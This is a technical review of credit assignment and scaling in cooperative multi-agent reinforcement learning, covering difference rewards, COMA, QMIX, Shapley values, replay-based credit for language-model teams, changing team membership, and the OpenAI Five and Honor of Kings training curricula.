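For ten agents with ten actions each, $A$ is 10, whereas an earlier bound contained all 10¹⁰ combinations of actions. For the two correlated equilibria, the agents train separately but must share a random seed when they use the finished policies, so that their random choices match. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* that the number of samples needed to find a Nash equilibrium in general games can grow exponentially with the number of players.

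An equilibrium can be a very bad outcome for a team. If everyone chooses wrongly in the all-or-nothing game, the reward is zero and no agent can improve it alone, so the outcome satisfies all three definitions of equilibrium. V-learning avoids exponential growth partly because it isn't guaranteed to find the best joint policy. If only one of the 10¹⁰ joint actions earned a reward, any method would need about five billion attempts on average to find it.

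The number of agents appears in these bounds only inside a logarithm, whereas growth in the additive game is linear. The bounds grow this slowly only if the tolerance $\varepsilon$ stays fixed as the team grows. V-learning assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. On that scale, one agent in a team of a hundred can change the reward by only 0.01. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a team in which everyone always picks the wrong action still counts as being at equilibrium. For the guarantee to apply to each agent's choice, $\varepsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/n$, and the bound then grows with $n^2$.

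Removing the product of action counts from a bound can also make other parts of the bound larger. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removes it for games in which each agent prepares for the worst case within a range of transition probabilities. With ten-step episodes, a tolerance of 0.1 and shifts of up to 10% of the probability, the new bound is smaller than the older one only if the number of joint actions exceeds about 10⁷ times the number of actions per agent. Ten agents with ten actions each are well above this threshold, and three are far below it.

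V-learning also doesn't solve the problem of changing teams, because its guarantees apply to one game with fixed players, rewards and transition probabilities. If a new member changes the rewards or transitions, the stored values no longer apply. We could include the team's composition in the state, so that a single run covers many teams. But with ten types of agent and teams of ten, this would multiply both the number of states and the bound by 92,378. Each team would still have its own entries, so the agents would learn nothing about one team from experience with another.

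Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) replace the tables with functions that can share information between states. Their bounds no longer depend on the number of states, provided that functions of the chosen form can represent the relevant values. If this method were applied to team compositions, one such function would have to fit the values for every team.

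## How far do methods for assigning credit reduce the burden?

Several methods give each agent a cleaner learning signal than the shared reward. Most of them compare the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had acted differently. That second result never happened, so the methods calculate it from a known reward function, predict it with a neural network, or have the team go back and try the other action.

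### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed *difference rewards* around 2000. Each agent receives the team's reward minus what the team would have earned if that agent had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) sets out one version, the "Wonderful Life" reward:

$$D_i = G(\mathbf{u}) - G(\mathbf{u}^{-i}, c_i)$$

Here $G(\mathbf{u})$ is the team's reward for the joint action $\mathbf{u}$, $\mathbf{u}^{-i}$ contains the actions of agent $i$'s teammates, and $c_i$ is agent $i$'s default action.

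In the additive game, suppose that doing nothing contributes 0 and that 53 of an agent's 99 teammates choose correctly. Without the agent's contribution, the team's reward is 53 − 46 = 7. If the agent chooses correctly, the team's reward is 8 and the agent's difference reward is 8 − 7 = 1. If it chooses wrongly, its difference reward is 6 − 7 = −1. The teammates' total cancels out regardless of its value, so the agent needs one trial of each action instead of 792.

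The difference reward subtracts a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so any change of action that raises the difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* (2003) gives the general form, in which the subtracted term can be any function of the teammates' actions. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003), it is generally impossible to keep this alignment with the team's reward and also make every agent's reward depend only on its own action.

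Much of the difficulty remains in the all-or-nothing game. If the default is the wrong action, the second term is always zero and the difference reward is just the shared reward. If the default is the correct action, the difference reward is −1 when the agent is the only one to choose wrongly, and 0 otherwise. With ten agents choosing at random, each agent gets a non-zero signal in only 1 of 1,024 trials on average, whichever default is used.

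Yang and Liu point out that difference rewards also require a reward function or simulator that can evaluate actions nobody took. A team of $n$ agents needs $n$ extra evaluations per step. If actions have delayed effects, each evaluation requires simulating the rest of the game.

### Predicting the missing result

Without a simulator, a network can learn to predict what would have happened. Foerster and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 as counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA. It trains a centralised critic to estimate $Q(s, \mathbf{u})$, then compares the estimate for the action an agent took with the average over all the actions it could have taken, weighted by their probabilities:

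$$A^i(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{a} \pi^i(a \mid o^i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-i}, a)\big)$$

The teammates' actions stay fixed, so for four predators with six actions each, the critic has to compute 24 values per step instead of 1,296, one for each joint action.

Yang and Liu say the variance of COMA's gradient estimate grows linearly with team size. With an exact critic, however, it wouldn't grow in the additive game, because the teammates' contributions cancel as they do in a difference reward. The critic is hard to obtain because it has to learn the effect of everyone's actions from the shared reward. With a hundred agents, that generally takes about a hundred trials even in this simple game. In the all-or-nothing game with ten agents, an exact critic only halves the number of trials an agent needs to measure its effect, from 8,176 to 4,088 per action. The agent's choice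 still makes no difference in 511 of every 512 trials.

### Splitting the team's value

VDN predicts the team's return by adding up a separate value function $Q_i$ for each agent:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h^i, u^i)$$

where $h^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. QMIX combines the agents' values with a *mixing network*, which can take a more complicated form as long as raising any agent's value never lowers the total:

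$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0$$

Training adjusts all the functions together so that $Q_{tot}$ matches the shared reward plus the discounted value of the best joint action in the next state. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with the highest $Q_i$, and together these choices maximise $Q_{tot}$. Ten agents with ten actions each can therefore find the best of ten billion joint actions by comparing only 100 values in total.

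This works only if the task has the right structure. In Forkel and colleagues' three-choice game, matching on A or on B scores 2, mixing A and B loses 2, and C guarantees 1. A is better than B when the partner chooses A, so QMIX requires $Q_1(A) > Q_1(B)$. It requires the opposite when the partner chooses B, and no $Q_1$ can satisfy both. If VDN learns from random play, its best fit predicts 1.44 for C with C and 0.11 for A with A, so both players choose C and score 1 instead of the possible 2.

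Even when a method's structure fits the game, it still has to learn the values from shared rewards. VDN can represent the additive game perfectly, but it has to estimate about as many numbers as there are agents. With QMIX, which can represent the all-or-nothing game, the agents still have to happen to choose the correct joint action before there is anything to learn.

### Shapley values

Difference rewards can also give odd results when agents duplicate one another's work. Suppose three predators of strength 2 attack a prey of health 3. Any two could have killed it, so removing one changes nothing, and all three receive a difference reward of zero. A zero reward is reasonable for any one predator, since it could have gone elsewhere, but if all three respond by leaving, the prey survives.

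*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, divide the reward so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine the agents joining the team one at a time in a random order. An agent's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the reward:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all agents, and $v(C)$ is the reward that the group (or *coalition*) $C$ would earn without the others. In the example, the second predator to arrive always turns failure into success. Each predator comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

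The sum has $2^{n-1}$ terms, one for each coalition the agent could join. That is 512 terms for ten agents and 524,288 for twenty. Computing all twenty agents' shares takes $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ evaluations of $v$, because each evaluation can be reused across agents.

For large teams, sampling random orders takes far fewer evaluations than calculating the exact answer. Suppose each arrival changes the reward by either 0 or 1, and the average share is $1/n$. Estimating such a share with a standard error a quarter of its size takes $16(n-1)$ orders, each with $n$ evaluations. This comes to 6,080 evaluations for twenty agents and 1,440 for ten, although the exact answer for ten agents needs only 1,024. The number of evaluations grows with the square of team size rather than exponentially, but it is still substantial if the agents need new shares at every step.

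In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) call the exact calculation intractable for large systems. Their method samples coalitions inside a neural network that divides an episode's final reward among agents and time steps. Each share is a positive fraction of that reward, so an agent that harmed a winning team still receives some credit, though it should receive less than its teammates if the network is accurate.

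### Ignoring teammates an agent can't affect

If the environment gives each agent its own reward and the aim is to maximise the sum, an agent's learning signal contains one term for each teammate. Many of these terms may be pure noise. For example, a robot at one end of a warehouse probably has no effect on the next few deliveries at the other end.

*Partial reward decoupling* drops the irrelevant terms. In the version by Kapoor, Freed and colleagues (2024), in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization*, a critic predicts each agent's future rewards from everyone's states and actions. It multiplies the information about each teammate's action by an *attention weight*. If the weight that agent $j$'s prediction gives to agent $i$'s action is close to zero, then agent $i$ ignores agent $j$'s rewards when it learns. The remaining agents form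 $i$'s *relevant set* $R_i$, and its gradient estimate becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i \sum_{j \in R_i} \hat{A}_{ij}$$

where $\hat{A}_{ij}$ is the estimated effect of agent $i$'s action on agent $j$'s future rewards. A softer variant multiplies each teammate's rewards by the attention weight, with no cut-off.

One test had 24 agents in three groups of eight, with penalties only for collisions within a group. The critic learned to give almost no weight to agents in other groups. Reducing the number of terms from 24 to eight would cut the variance to a third if the terms were uncorrelated and equally noisy, or to a ninth if they were perfectly correlated. Kapoor and colleagues describe their upper bound on the variance as roughly linear in team size, but it is quadratic when the terms are equally noisy. The method also estimates the advantages with one call to the critic per agent,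 so it makes 24 calls where an earlier version could need 576.

Over seven tasks with five seeds each, only QMIX beat the soft variant, and only on one task. The gradient estimates also avoided MAPPO's spikes in variance. Unlike MAPPO, however, the new method both drops irrelevant rewards and subtracts a baseline that depends on the teammates' actions, much as COMA does. The comparison with MAPPO doesn't show how much each change contributed.

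Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling helps little when most agents affect one another. It also needs individual rewards, so when a task has only a shared reward, they first divide it in proportion to the average attention each agent's action receives. In the additive game, every agent matters equally, so all would get the same share, and this division alone would not remove any noise.

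### Using a model of a good system state

Some engineering problems already have a formula that describes a good state of the whole system. For example, servers in a data centre usually work best when each carries a load in proportion to its capacity. Yang and Liu's *descent-guided policy gradient* uses such a formula to give each agent a direction in which to adjust its policy.

The method first calculates the reference state $\tilde{x}$, such as the ideal load on every server. It then measures how far the actual state $x$ is from the reference, using half the squared distance between them. The effect of agent $i$'s action on this distance is approximately $(x - \tilde{x}) \cdot z_i$, where $z_i$ is the change the action makes to the state. Finally, the method combines this with the usual estimate of the advantage:

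$$\hat{A}_i = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A} - \alpha\,(x - \tilde{x}) \cdot z_i$$

Suppose an agent places a job of size 2 on a server, which brings its load to 12 when the ideal is 10. The last product is 2 × (12 − 10) = 4, which counts against the choice. If the load had been 7 after the placement, the product would have been 2 × (7 − 10) = −6, which counts in favour. This term depends only on the server that received the job, so its noise doesn't grow with the number of agents as long as each server receives a limited number of jobs per step.

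Yang and Liu measured how variance changes with team size in a one-step congestion game, in which each of $N$ agents places one unit of demand on one of $N$ resources. The shared reward is the negative of the sum, over all resources, of squared load divided by capacity. They sampled 4,000 joint actions for each of five random set-ups at every team size. The variance of the ordinary gradient estimate rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents, while the variance of the guidance term levelled off at about 2.

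This game doesn't show that guidance is better than older ways of assigning credit, because the only comparison was with the ordinary policy gradient. One older method, the difference reward, gives an agent $-(2x-1)/c$ for picking a resource with capacity $c$ that ends up with load $x$. This reward also depends on a single resource, so its variance wouldn't grow with the team either.

The claim that the combined estimate has constant variance also depends on the weight $\alpha$. As the team grows, the weight that minimises the variance tends to 1, and a weight of 1 means the agents ignore the shared reward. Most of the large experiments used an $\alpha$ of 0.9, which leaves 1% of the ordinary variance. In the congestion game with 1,500 agents, the remaining variance would be 57, and it would still grow roughly linearly with team size. Yang and Liu's theorem that training time doesn't depend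 on team size holds $\alpha$ fixed but treats the variance as constant. If the variance grows linearly instead, the bound on training time grows at least linearly for any $\alpha$. But the proof leaves out the progress that the guidance itself produces, so actual training may be much faster than the bound suggests.

In practice, the method scaled well in a simulated data centre with one job dispatcher per server. It did about as well as MAPPO and IPPO with two agents and far better with ten, scoring −9.69 against MAPPO's −29.40 and IPPO's −28.71. MAPPO and IPPO also trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. With up to 1,500 agents, the new method took fewer than ten episodes on average, each lasting 3,000 steps, to come within 10% of its final reward. Training with 1,500 agents took about 35 minutes on a laptop.

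| Task and method | 10 agents | 200 agents | 1,500 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre: descent-guided | −13.19 | −10.51 | −10.41 |
| Data centre: central "best fit" rule | −12.15 | −10.58 | −10.66 |
| Power grid: descent-guided | −13.99 | −14.72 | −13.83 |
| Power grid: central greedy controller | −19.66 | −17.70 | −18.15 |

With 1,500 servers, each agent picked one of 75 clusters, and a fixed rule picked the server within it. Picking clusters at random scored −29.01, so the learned policy still accounts for most of the performance.

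Someone using the method must specify the system state, derive a reference, and check that moving towards it improves the team's reward. For the data centre, Yang and Liu prove that moving towards the reference balances the load, but they assume that this also improves the actual reward, which includes queues and energy use. Power grids, traffic and communication networks have suitable formulas, but the predator game has no obvious one because the best positions depend on which predators can capture which prey together.

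### Replaying a team of language models

Some teams of language models can return to an earlier state and try a different action, which physical robots can't do. If the agents communicate only through text and a log records everything each one reads, the log is enough to restart the team from any point. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use such restarts in *The Trace Is the State* to measure the value of each message.

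Their method, C3, goes back to the moment before a message and samples $n$ alternative messages from the same agent. For each alternative, the rest of the team finishes the task $c$ times. The credit for alternative $j$ is its average reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}_k$$

If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the final reward after a given message, the first average has variance $\sigma^2/c$ and the second has variance $\sigma^2/(c(n-1))$. Adding them gives

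$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{A}_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n-1}\right) = \frac{n^2}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{B_u}$$

where $B_u = nc$ is the number of replays for that decision. The number of agents doesn't appear. The later agents' random choices still add noise, but all of it is inside $\sigma^2$. In these tasks the final answer is either right or wrong, so the reward is 0 or 1 and $\sigma^2$ can't exceed 1/4, however many agents there are. With an additive reward, $\sigma^2$ could grow with the number of agents still to act.

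Across six workflows with two to ten decisions, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times what the formula predicts. In a two-agent team, where one agent planned how to solve a maths problem and the other solved it, C3 also ranked plans much more accurately than a learned critic. With four replays per alternative, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate ranking based on 16 replays, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data.

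Credit can be harder to assign in a longer chain even when the noise is constant, because the differences between messages can shrink. Chen and colleagues split the replays into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. For the first message, the correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, and 0.16, 0.15 and 0.01 in chains of three, five and ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent only restates the problem, so its exact wording hardly affects the answer.

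Matching the two-agent chain's reliability would take about 55 times as many replays, or roughly 220 per alternative. Each replay would also involve nine later agents instead of one. Assessing a single decision with four alternatives would therefore take about 7,900 messages, compared with 16 in the two-agent chain. That would rarely be worthwhile for a message that matters so little, but the calculation shows that the number of agents can still affect how much work the assessment takes.

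Even with a fixed number of replays per decision, assessing every message takes more computation in longer chains. With four alternatives per decision and four replays of each, it takes 24 messages in a chain of two and 760 in a chain of ten. If the total number of replays is fixed, each decision gets fewer as the chain grows. Eight replays spread over five or more decisions allow fewer than two alternatives for each, which is too few to compare.

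For short chains, replaying can save work because everything before the decision can be reused. In training, C3 sampled two plans and four solutions to each, which took ten messages. Eight complete runs would have taken 16. With answers limited to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

The training results depend heavily on the limit on message length. With a limit of 512 tokens, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, a set of maths problems, compared with 69.3% for MAPPO and 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same credit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 reached 89.5%, MAPPO 88.9% and the untrained model 88.5%. Some of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to write shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues trained only teams of two or three agents, all using a small model.

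Replaying a logged run gives unbiased credit only if the log records everything that affects what happens next, including search results, stored memories and the choice of who acts. Random components can be resampled, but this adds noise. If an agent has changed an outside database that nobody can restore, the credit is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

### When the team changes

Suppose a predator of strength 1 has always hunted health-3 prey with a partner of strength 2. When the partner attacks, joining in earns the team 1 point. If another predator of strength 1 replaces the partner, joining in earns nothing. A simulator computes the new value immediately, while a critic trained only with the old partner may still predict 1.

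| Method | Source of credit | After a change of members |
|---|---|---|
| Difference rewards, Shapley values | Reward function or simulator | Recompute with the new team |
| Descent-guided policy gradient | Formula for a good system state | Recompute the reference state |
| C3 | Replays | Replay with the new team |
| COMA, partial reward decoupling | Learned critic | Relearn, unless the critic generalises |
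| VDN, QMIX | Learned value for each agent | Relearn, unless the values generalise |

Recomputing credit for every new team still takes computation, and it doesn't update the agents' policies. The agents have to learn from the new credit unless they can already adapt. VDN can add or drop a member's term without changing the formula, but the remaining values still reflect the old team. QMIX has a further limit, because its standard mixing network takes a fixed number of inputs.

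Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, argue that centralised critics and value factorisation both have to work out credit again when members leave or join. They trained MAPPO and a single-agent method, DQN, to fight fires on a 3×3 grid. In some versions, firefighters dropped out to recharge, new fires started, or equipment wore out. Rewards fell in all these versions, training losses became noisier, and learning took about 1.2 times as long. They attribute this to misassigned credit, but they did not measure credit directly, and a team with absent firefighters would put out fewer fires even if credit were assigned perfectly.

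A change of members can also distort credit at the moment it happens. Suppose an agent can stay where it is or move to cover a teammate's position, just as a weaker robot may be replacing that teammate. The average returns might be:

| Action | Teammate stays | Weaker robot replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 4 |
| Cover | 9 | 7 |

If both actions and both events are equally likely, the average return is 7.5 overall and 5.5 during a replacement. Covering during a replacement earns 7, which is 1.5 better than the average for that event, but it looks like a mistake when compared with the overall average.

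*Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) uses this second comparison. Its critic separates the value of an action, the effect of the replacement, and the extra value an action has because of the replacement. The agents get no credit or blame for the replacement itself, on the assumption that their actions didn't cause it. Under that assumption, the ordinary comparison is also right on average, so the correction reduces noise without changing what the agents should learn.

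The benefit in the experiments was small. Four agents had to cover a set of landmarks while weak agents replaced capable ones. The new method had an average return of −32.06, compared with −32.09 for a critic that only received information about the replacements and −32.17 for MAPPO. These differences are far smaller than the reported uncertainties of about 0.7. With the most frequent replacements, the scores were −38.33, −39.21 and −39.30, respectively. More accurate credit also doesn't always produce a better policy. In a separate artificial task where the correct credit was known, the method beat both alternatives, but a version with less accurate credit overall earned a higher return (374 against 341).

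The team in the landmark task always had four members, and training included replacements of the same sort. None of these studies trains agents in one team, moves them to a team with a different composition, and compares how quickly they recover when credit is recomputed with how quickly they recover when it is relearned. Mahajan and colleagues come closest in their predator experiments, which tested VDN and QMIX in new teams but measured returns, not the accuracy of the credit.

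## Can training on a sample of teams replace training on each one?

Researchers can train one network on a sample of teams and then use it with all possible teams. The two largest tests of this idea are game-playing systems from 2019 and 2020, one for *Dota 2* and one for *Honor of Kings*. Their training records show what happens as the pool of heroes grows.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played *Dota 2* with 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Five copies of one network controlled a team's five heroes, and an extra input indicated which hero each copy was playing. For every training game, the system drew both teams at random from these 17 heroes. The network played 80% of games against its latest version and the rest against older ones.

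*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that training took about 770 petaflop/s-days over ten months. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

With 17 heroes, this was a weak test of how the system handled unfamiliar line-ups. OpenAI reported in April 2019 that the system had played about 45,000 years of *Dota 2* against itself. At 45 minutes a game, that is roughly 500 million games, enough to play each of the 4.9 million possible line-ups about a hundred times. One network did replace millions of separate networks, but it had probably practised most of the line-ups it later played. With 40 heroes, the same number of games would cover at most one in 400 possible line-ups.

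The same post reports that training slowed very little when OpenAI enlarged the pool from 5 heroes to 18. OpenAI then spent several weeks training with up to 25, and play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG.

Berner and colleagues later compared the early stages of training with pools of 17 and 80 heroes. With 80, the network improved at about 0.8 times the speed it did with 17. They call this 20% slower, which means the network needed about 25% more training to reach the same skill. Each hero appears only about a fifth as often in the larger pool, so if practice with one hero had not helped with the others, training would have taken nearly five times as long. The network must therefore have transferred a lot of what it learned between heroes.

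However, early training probably teaches mostly skills that every hero needs, such as moving around and collecting gold. The test games also used only the five heroes in the smallest pool. The experiment therefore shows that practising with 75 other heroes did little harm to the network's play with these five, but it did not test how well the network could play the other 75.

OpenAI also avoided restarting training whenever the game or the network changed. In a procedure it called surgery, engineers altered the network's structure so that, where possible, it gave the same action probabilities as before, and then resumed training. They did this more than twenty times. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each major change would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. But a network trained from scratch on the final version of the game needed only two months and beat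 the old one in over 98% of games, so reusing the network saved time while the game kept changing but reduced its final skill.

### Four teachers and one student

Tencent trained its *Honor of Kings* system in three phases, a method that *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls curriculum self-play learning.

The researchers divided 40 heroes into four groups of ten, and each group into two teams of five. They used records of human matches to balance the teams. For each of these fixed line-ups, they trained a separate network, called a teacher, which learned by playing both sides. Each teacher had 9 million parameters, about half as many as the final network. Each took 72 hours to train, so training all four, two at a time, took 144 hours.

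**Distillation.** A single student network then learned to imitate all four teachers. The student played the fixed line-ups itself, and at every step the teacher for that line-up supplied its own action probabilities and value estimates. Because the student chose the actions, it also got the teacher's advice in situations that only its own mistakes would lead to. Training minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t H\big(\pi_i(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(s_t)\big) + \sum_{k} \big(\hat V_i^{k}(s_t) - \hat V_\theta^{k}(s_t)\big)^2\Big]$$

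where $\pi_i$ is the policy of teacher $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's. The first term is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log \pi_\theta(a)$, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. If a teacher attacks 80% of the time and retreats 20%, a student that does each half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while one that matches the teacher has 0.50. The second term compares five value estimates $\hat V^k$, which predict different kinds of reward, such as those for collecting gold, damaging enemies and winning. After 48 hours, the student was almost as strong as its teachers.

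Finally, the student trained on line-ups drawn at random from all 40 heroes. Heroes from different groups now played on the same team for the first time. The first two phases had included only 80 of the 780 possible pairs of teammates.

| Hours of training | 20 heroes | 40 heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line-ups | 72 | 144 |
| Distillation | 48 | 48 |
| Random line-ups | 24 | 144 |
| Total | 144 | 336 |
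| Random line-ups from the start | 192 | Not converged after 480 |

With 40 heroes, the network that trained only on random line-ups was still 400 Elo points below the researchers' target after 480 hours. The target was the strength of a network trained with ten heroes. A player 400 points weaker than its opponent should win about one game in eleven.

Going from 20 heroes to 40 multiplied the number of line-ups by 4,588, but the final phase of training took only six times as long, and the whole process 2.3 times as long. This may be because a hero's best play depends mainly on a few of the other heroes. When line-ups are random, each pair of heroes is on the same team in about one game in 39, so training soon covers every pair even though most line-ups never occur.

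The curriculum's advantage over random line-ups could come from starting with fixed line-ups, using smaller networks at first, or adding a phase of imitation. The experiments compare the whole curriculum with random line-ups, so they don't show which part matters most. With only 20 heroes, the curriculum took a quarter less training time than random line-ups.

Training used 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs. The 40-hero system won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams in early 2020, and an earlier 20-hero version won all 30 of its matches.

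### Did OpenAI's training collapse?

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes OpenAI's attempt with 25 heroes as a case of "learning collapse", with "unacceptably slow training and degraded AI performance". OpenAI gave a milder account, reporting that its new heroes were still improving when time ran out. It suggested that the network might have been too small, that the larger pool needed better matchmaking, or that the new heroes needed more time to catch up, and it considered these problems solvable.

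The disagreement is partly about the word "collapse". Both companies agree that training with 25 heroes was too slow for OpenAI's purposes, but "collapse" suggests that more training wouldn't have helped, which OpenAI didn't report.

The experiments also measured different things. OpenAI's 25-hero run added heroes to a network that already played the others very well, so the new heroes faced strong opponents from the start. In its 80-hero run, the network began as a novice with every hero. That run also covered only early training, while Tencent required the strength of a fully trained ten-hero network. OpenAI's network had about 159 million parameters compared with Tencent's 17 million, so it had more capacity to learn the peculiarities of each hero. Neither company varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

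A later Tencent paper, *Learning Diverse Policies in MOBA Games via Macro-Goals* (2021), suggests that computing power was a large part of the problem. Du, Gao and colleagues trained networks by self-play on heroes chosen at random from the full pool of 102, and all their versions converged after 420 hours on 830 GPUs and 60,000 CPUs. Their pool allowed about 25,000 times as many line-ups as the 40-hero run that failed to converge, but they used only about 2.3 times as many GPU-hours, though the GPUs may have been of different types. The result seems to have been little noticed, since *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) still presents the 40-hero pool as the advance over OpenAI Five.

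The network converged, but it did not play every line-up well. Du and colleagues found that the standard version followed much the same strategy whichever heroes it had, collecting gold first and then fighting and pushing forward. Some line-ups call for a different strategy. For example, a team with a strong assassin can send it to steal resources from the enemy's side of the map in the first two minutes. Human players took an average of 0.56 of these resources, while the standard version never took any.

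To address this, Du and colleagues trained a second network on matches between top human players. It predicts where a player will go and what resources they will collect over the next 30 seconds, and the main network earns extra reward for moving towards these predicted goals. This raised the Elo score by 312 points with one unusual kind of line-up and by 560 with another, equivalent to winning about 86% and 96% of games against the standard version. Yet the two versions had almost the same win rate against the public, at 97.81% and 97.77%. An overall win rate can therefore hide a large loss of skill with particular line-ups.

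### Chosen line-ups and untested ones

The *Honor of Kings* system's win rate against people is a poor guide to how well it would play with a randomly chosen team, because the system includes a program that picks its heroes. The program uses predicted win rates learned from 30 million self-play samples, so it can avoid line-ups that the network plays badly. When the same network played both sides, teams picked by the program beat randomly picked teams in 86% of matches. If the program also picked the heroes in the matches against people, as seems likely, those results cover mostly favourable line-ups.

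This design makes sense if the operator can choose the team, but it doesn't help a warehouse manager who has to use whichever robots are working.

An agent that wins most of its games can also have a weakness that opponents can exploit repeatedly. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its public games, but according to Du and colleagues, one team beat it nine times with the same strategy of avoiding fights and pushing forward along the outer lanes. It lost those games because of the opponents' strategy, not the line-up.

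### Growing the team in stages

The *Honor of Kings* curriculum keeps the team size at five and widens the pool of possible members. Other curricula start with a small team and add agents, because exploration and credit assignment are easier with fewer agents.

*Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds large teams by cloning trained agents. The agents first train in a small team until they stop improving. The researchers then copy each agent, which doubles the team, and resume training. Going from three agents to 24 takes three doublings.

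The all-or-nothing game shows why this can work. Twenty untrained agents succeed in it only about once in a million trials. Suppose ten agents have learned to choose correctly 95% of the time, and each is cloned to make a team of twenty. If the clones need the same actions as the originals, the team succeeds in 36% of trials from the start, which gives it plenty of rewards to learn from.

The change from one stage to the next can be gradual. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) mixes two team sizes during training and shifts the mix towards the larger one over time. The next size can be one agent more or twice as many, and according to the paper, doubling usually works better.

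Some researchers add agents one at a time. *Decentralized Coverage Path Planning with Reinforcement Learning and Dual Guidance* (2022) starts with three agents and adds another whenever the team reaches a set level of performance, because random team sizes make learning slow and unstable. The algorithm compares each result with a moving average of recent ones, which is a poor baseline if the last game had three agents and the next has eight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) starts with two agents and freezes their policies while each new agent learns. The new agent's teammates are then predictable, but they can't adapt to it.

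Starting with small teams isn't always best. For example, two predators of strength 1 can never capture a prey of health 3, so they learn nothing about hunting it until a third joins them. *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022) argues against always moving from fewer agents to more. Its method adjusts the number of agents automatically during training, and the paper finds that such automatic curricula beat manually designed ones. It also warns against choosing the team size that earns the highest reward, because agents may have little left to learn from it.

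Many of these curricula aim at one final team size, so a different size would still need more training. Akman and Kucharski instead add sizes in stages and then test the same policy on larger teams without further training. For example, in a game where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the policy was trained with 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 agents and tested with 9 and 10. Across three games and four training methods, the methods that did best with familiar sizes also did best with the larger ones. The results don't show how much the curriculum helped, because all four methods used it. It's also unclear how much performance the team loses by not retraining, since there was no comparison with policies trained specifically for 9 or 10 agents.

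### Carrying roles over to a larger team

A larger team may need some agents to attack and others to defend. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) modified QMIX in *Learning to Transfer Role Assignment Across Team Sizes* so that it could carry such a division of labour from a small team to a larger one. Their mixing network calculates each agent's share in each role from that agent's own observation. The shares in each role add up to one, however many agents there are.

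The researchers tested this in a game where predators can collect arrows for hunting or tools for defending a camp. If a prey reaches a camp, the game ends with a penalty of 5. A team of four first learned from 50 demonstrations. They then transferred its networks to teams of eight, which continued to learn by trial and error. With three camps to defend, these teams learned to guard all of them and catch all the prey, while ordinary QMIX got stuck on a worse strategy.

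The demonstrations may account for some of this advantage. A StarCraft test compared Nguyen and colleagues' method with a more similar one from *From Few to More* (2019), which transfers the agents' policies but not the network that assigns credit. Teams grew from three marines to five and then nine, and Nguyen and colleagues' method performed better at both larger sizes. But with nine marines, it learned nothing useful without an additional loss that encouraged some roles to pursue long-term rewards and others short-term ones. The larger teams also needed further training, so the method reduces how much training each new team needs but not how many teams must be trained.

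### Merging sub-teams

Another way to reuse training is to teach different skills to different sub-teams and then combine them. *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition* (Fosong, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of five-a-side football, in which two attackers practise attacking while the other three players practise defending. All five then train together. In the experiments, the researchers trained four versions of each of two sub-teams and paired every version of one with every version of the other, which made 16 teams from eight sub-teams. With ten versions of each, 20 sub-teams would make 100 teams.

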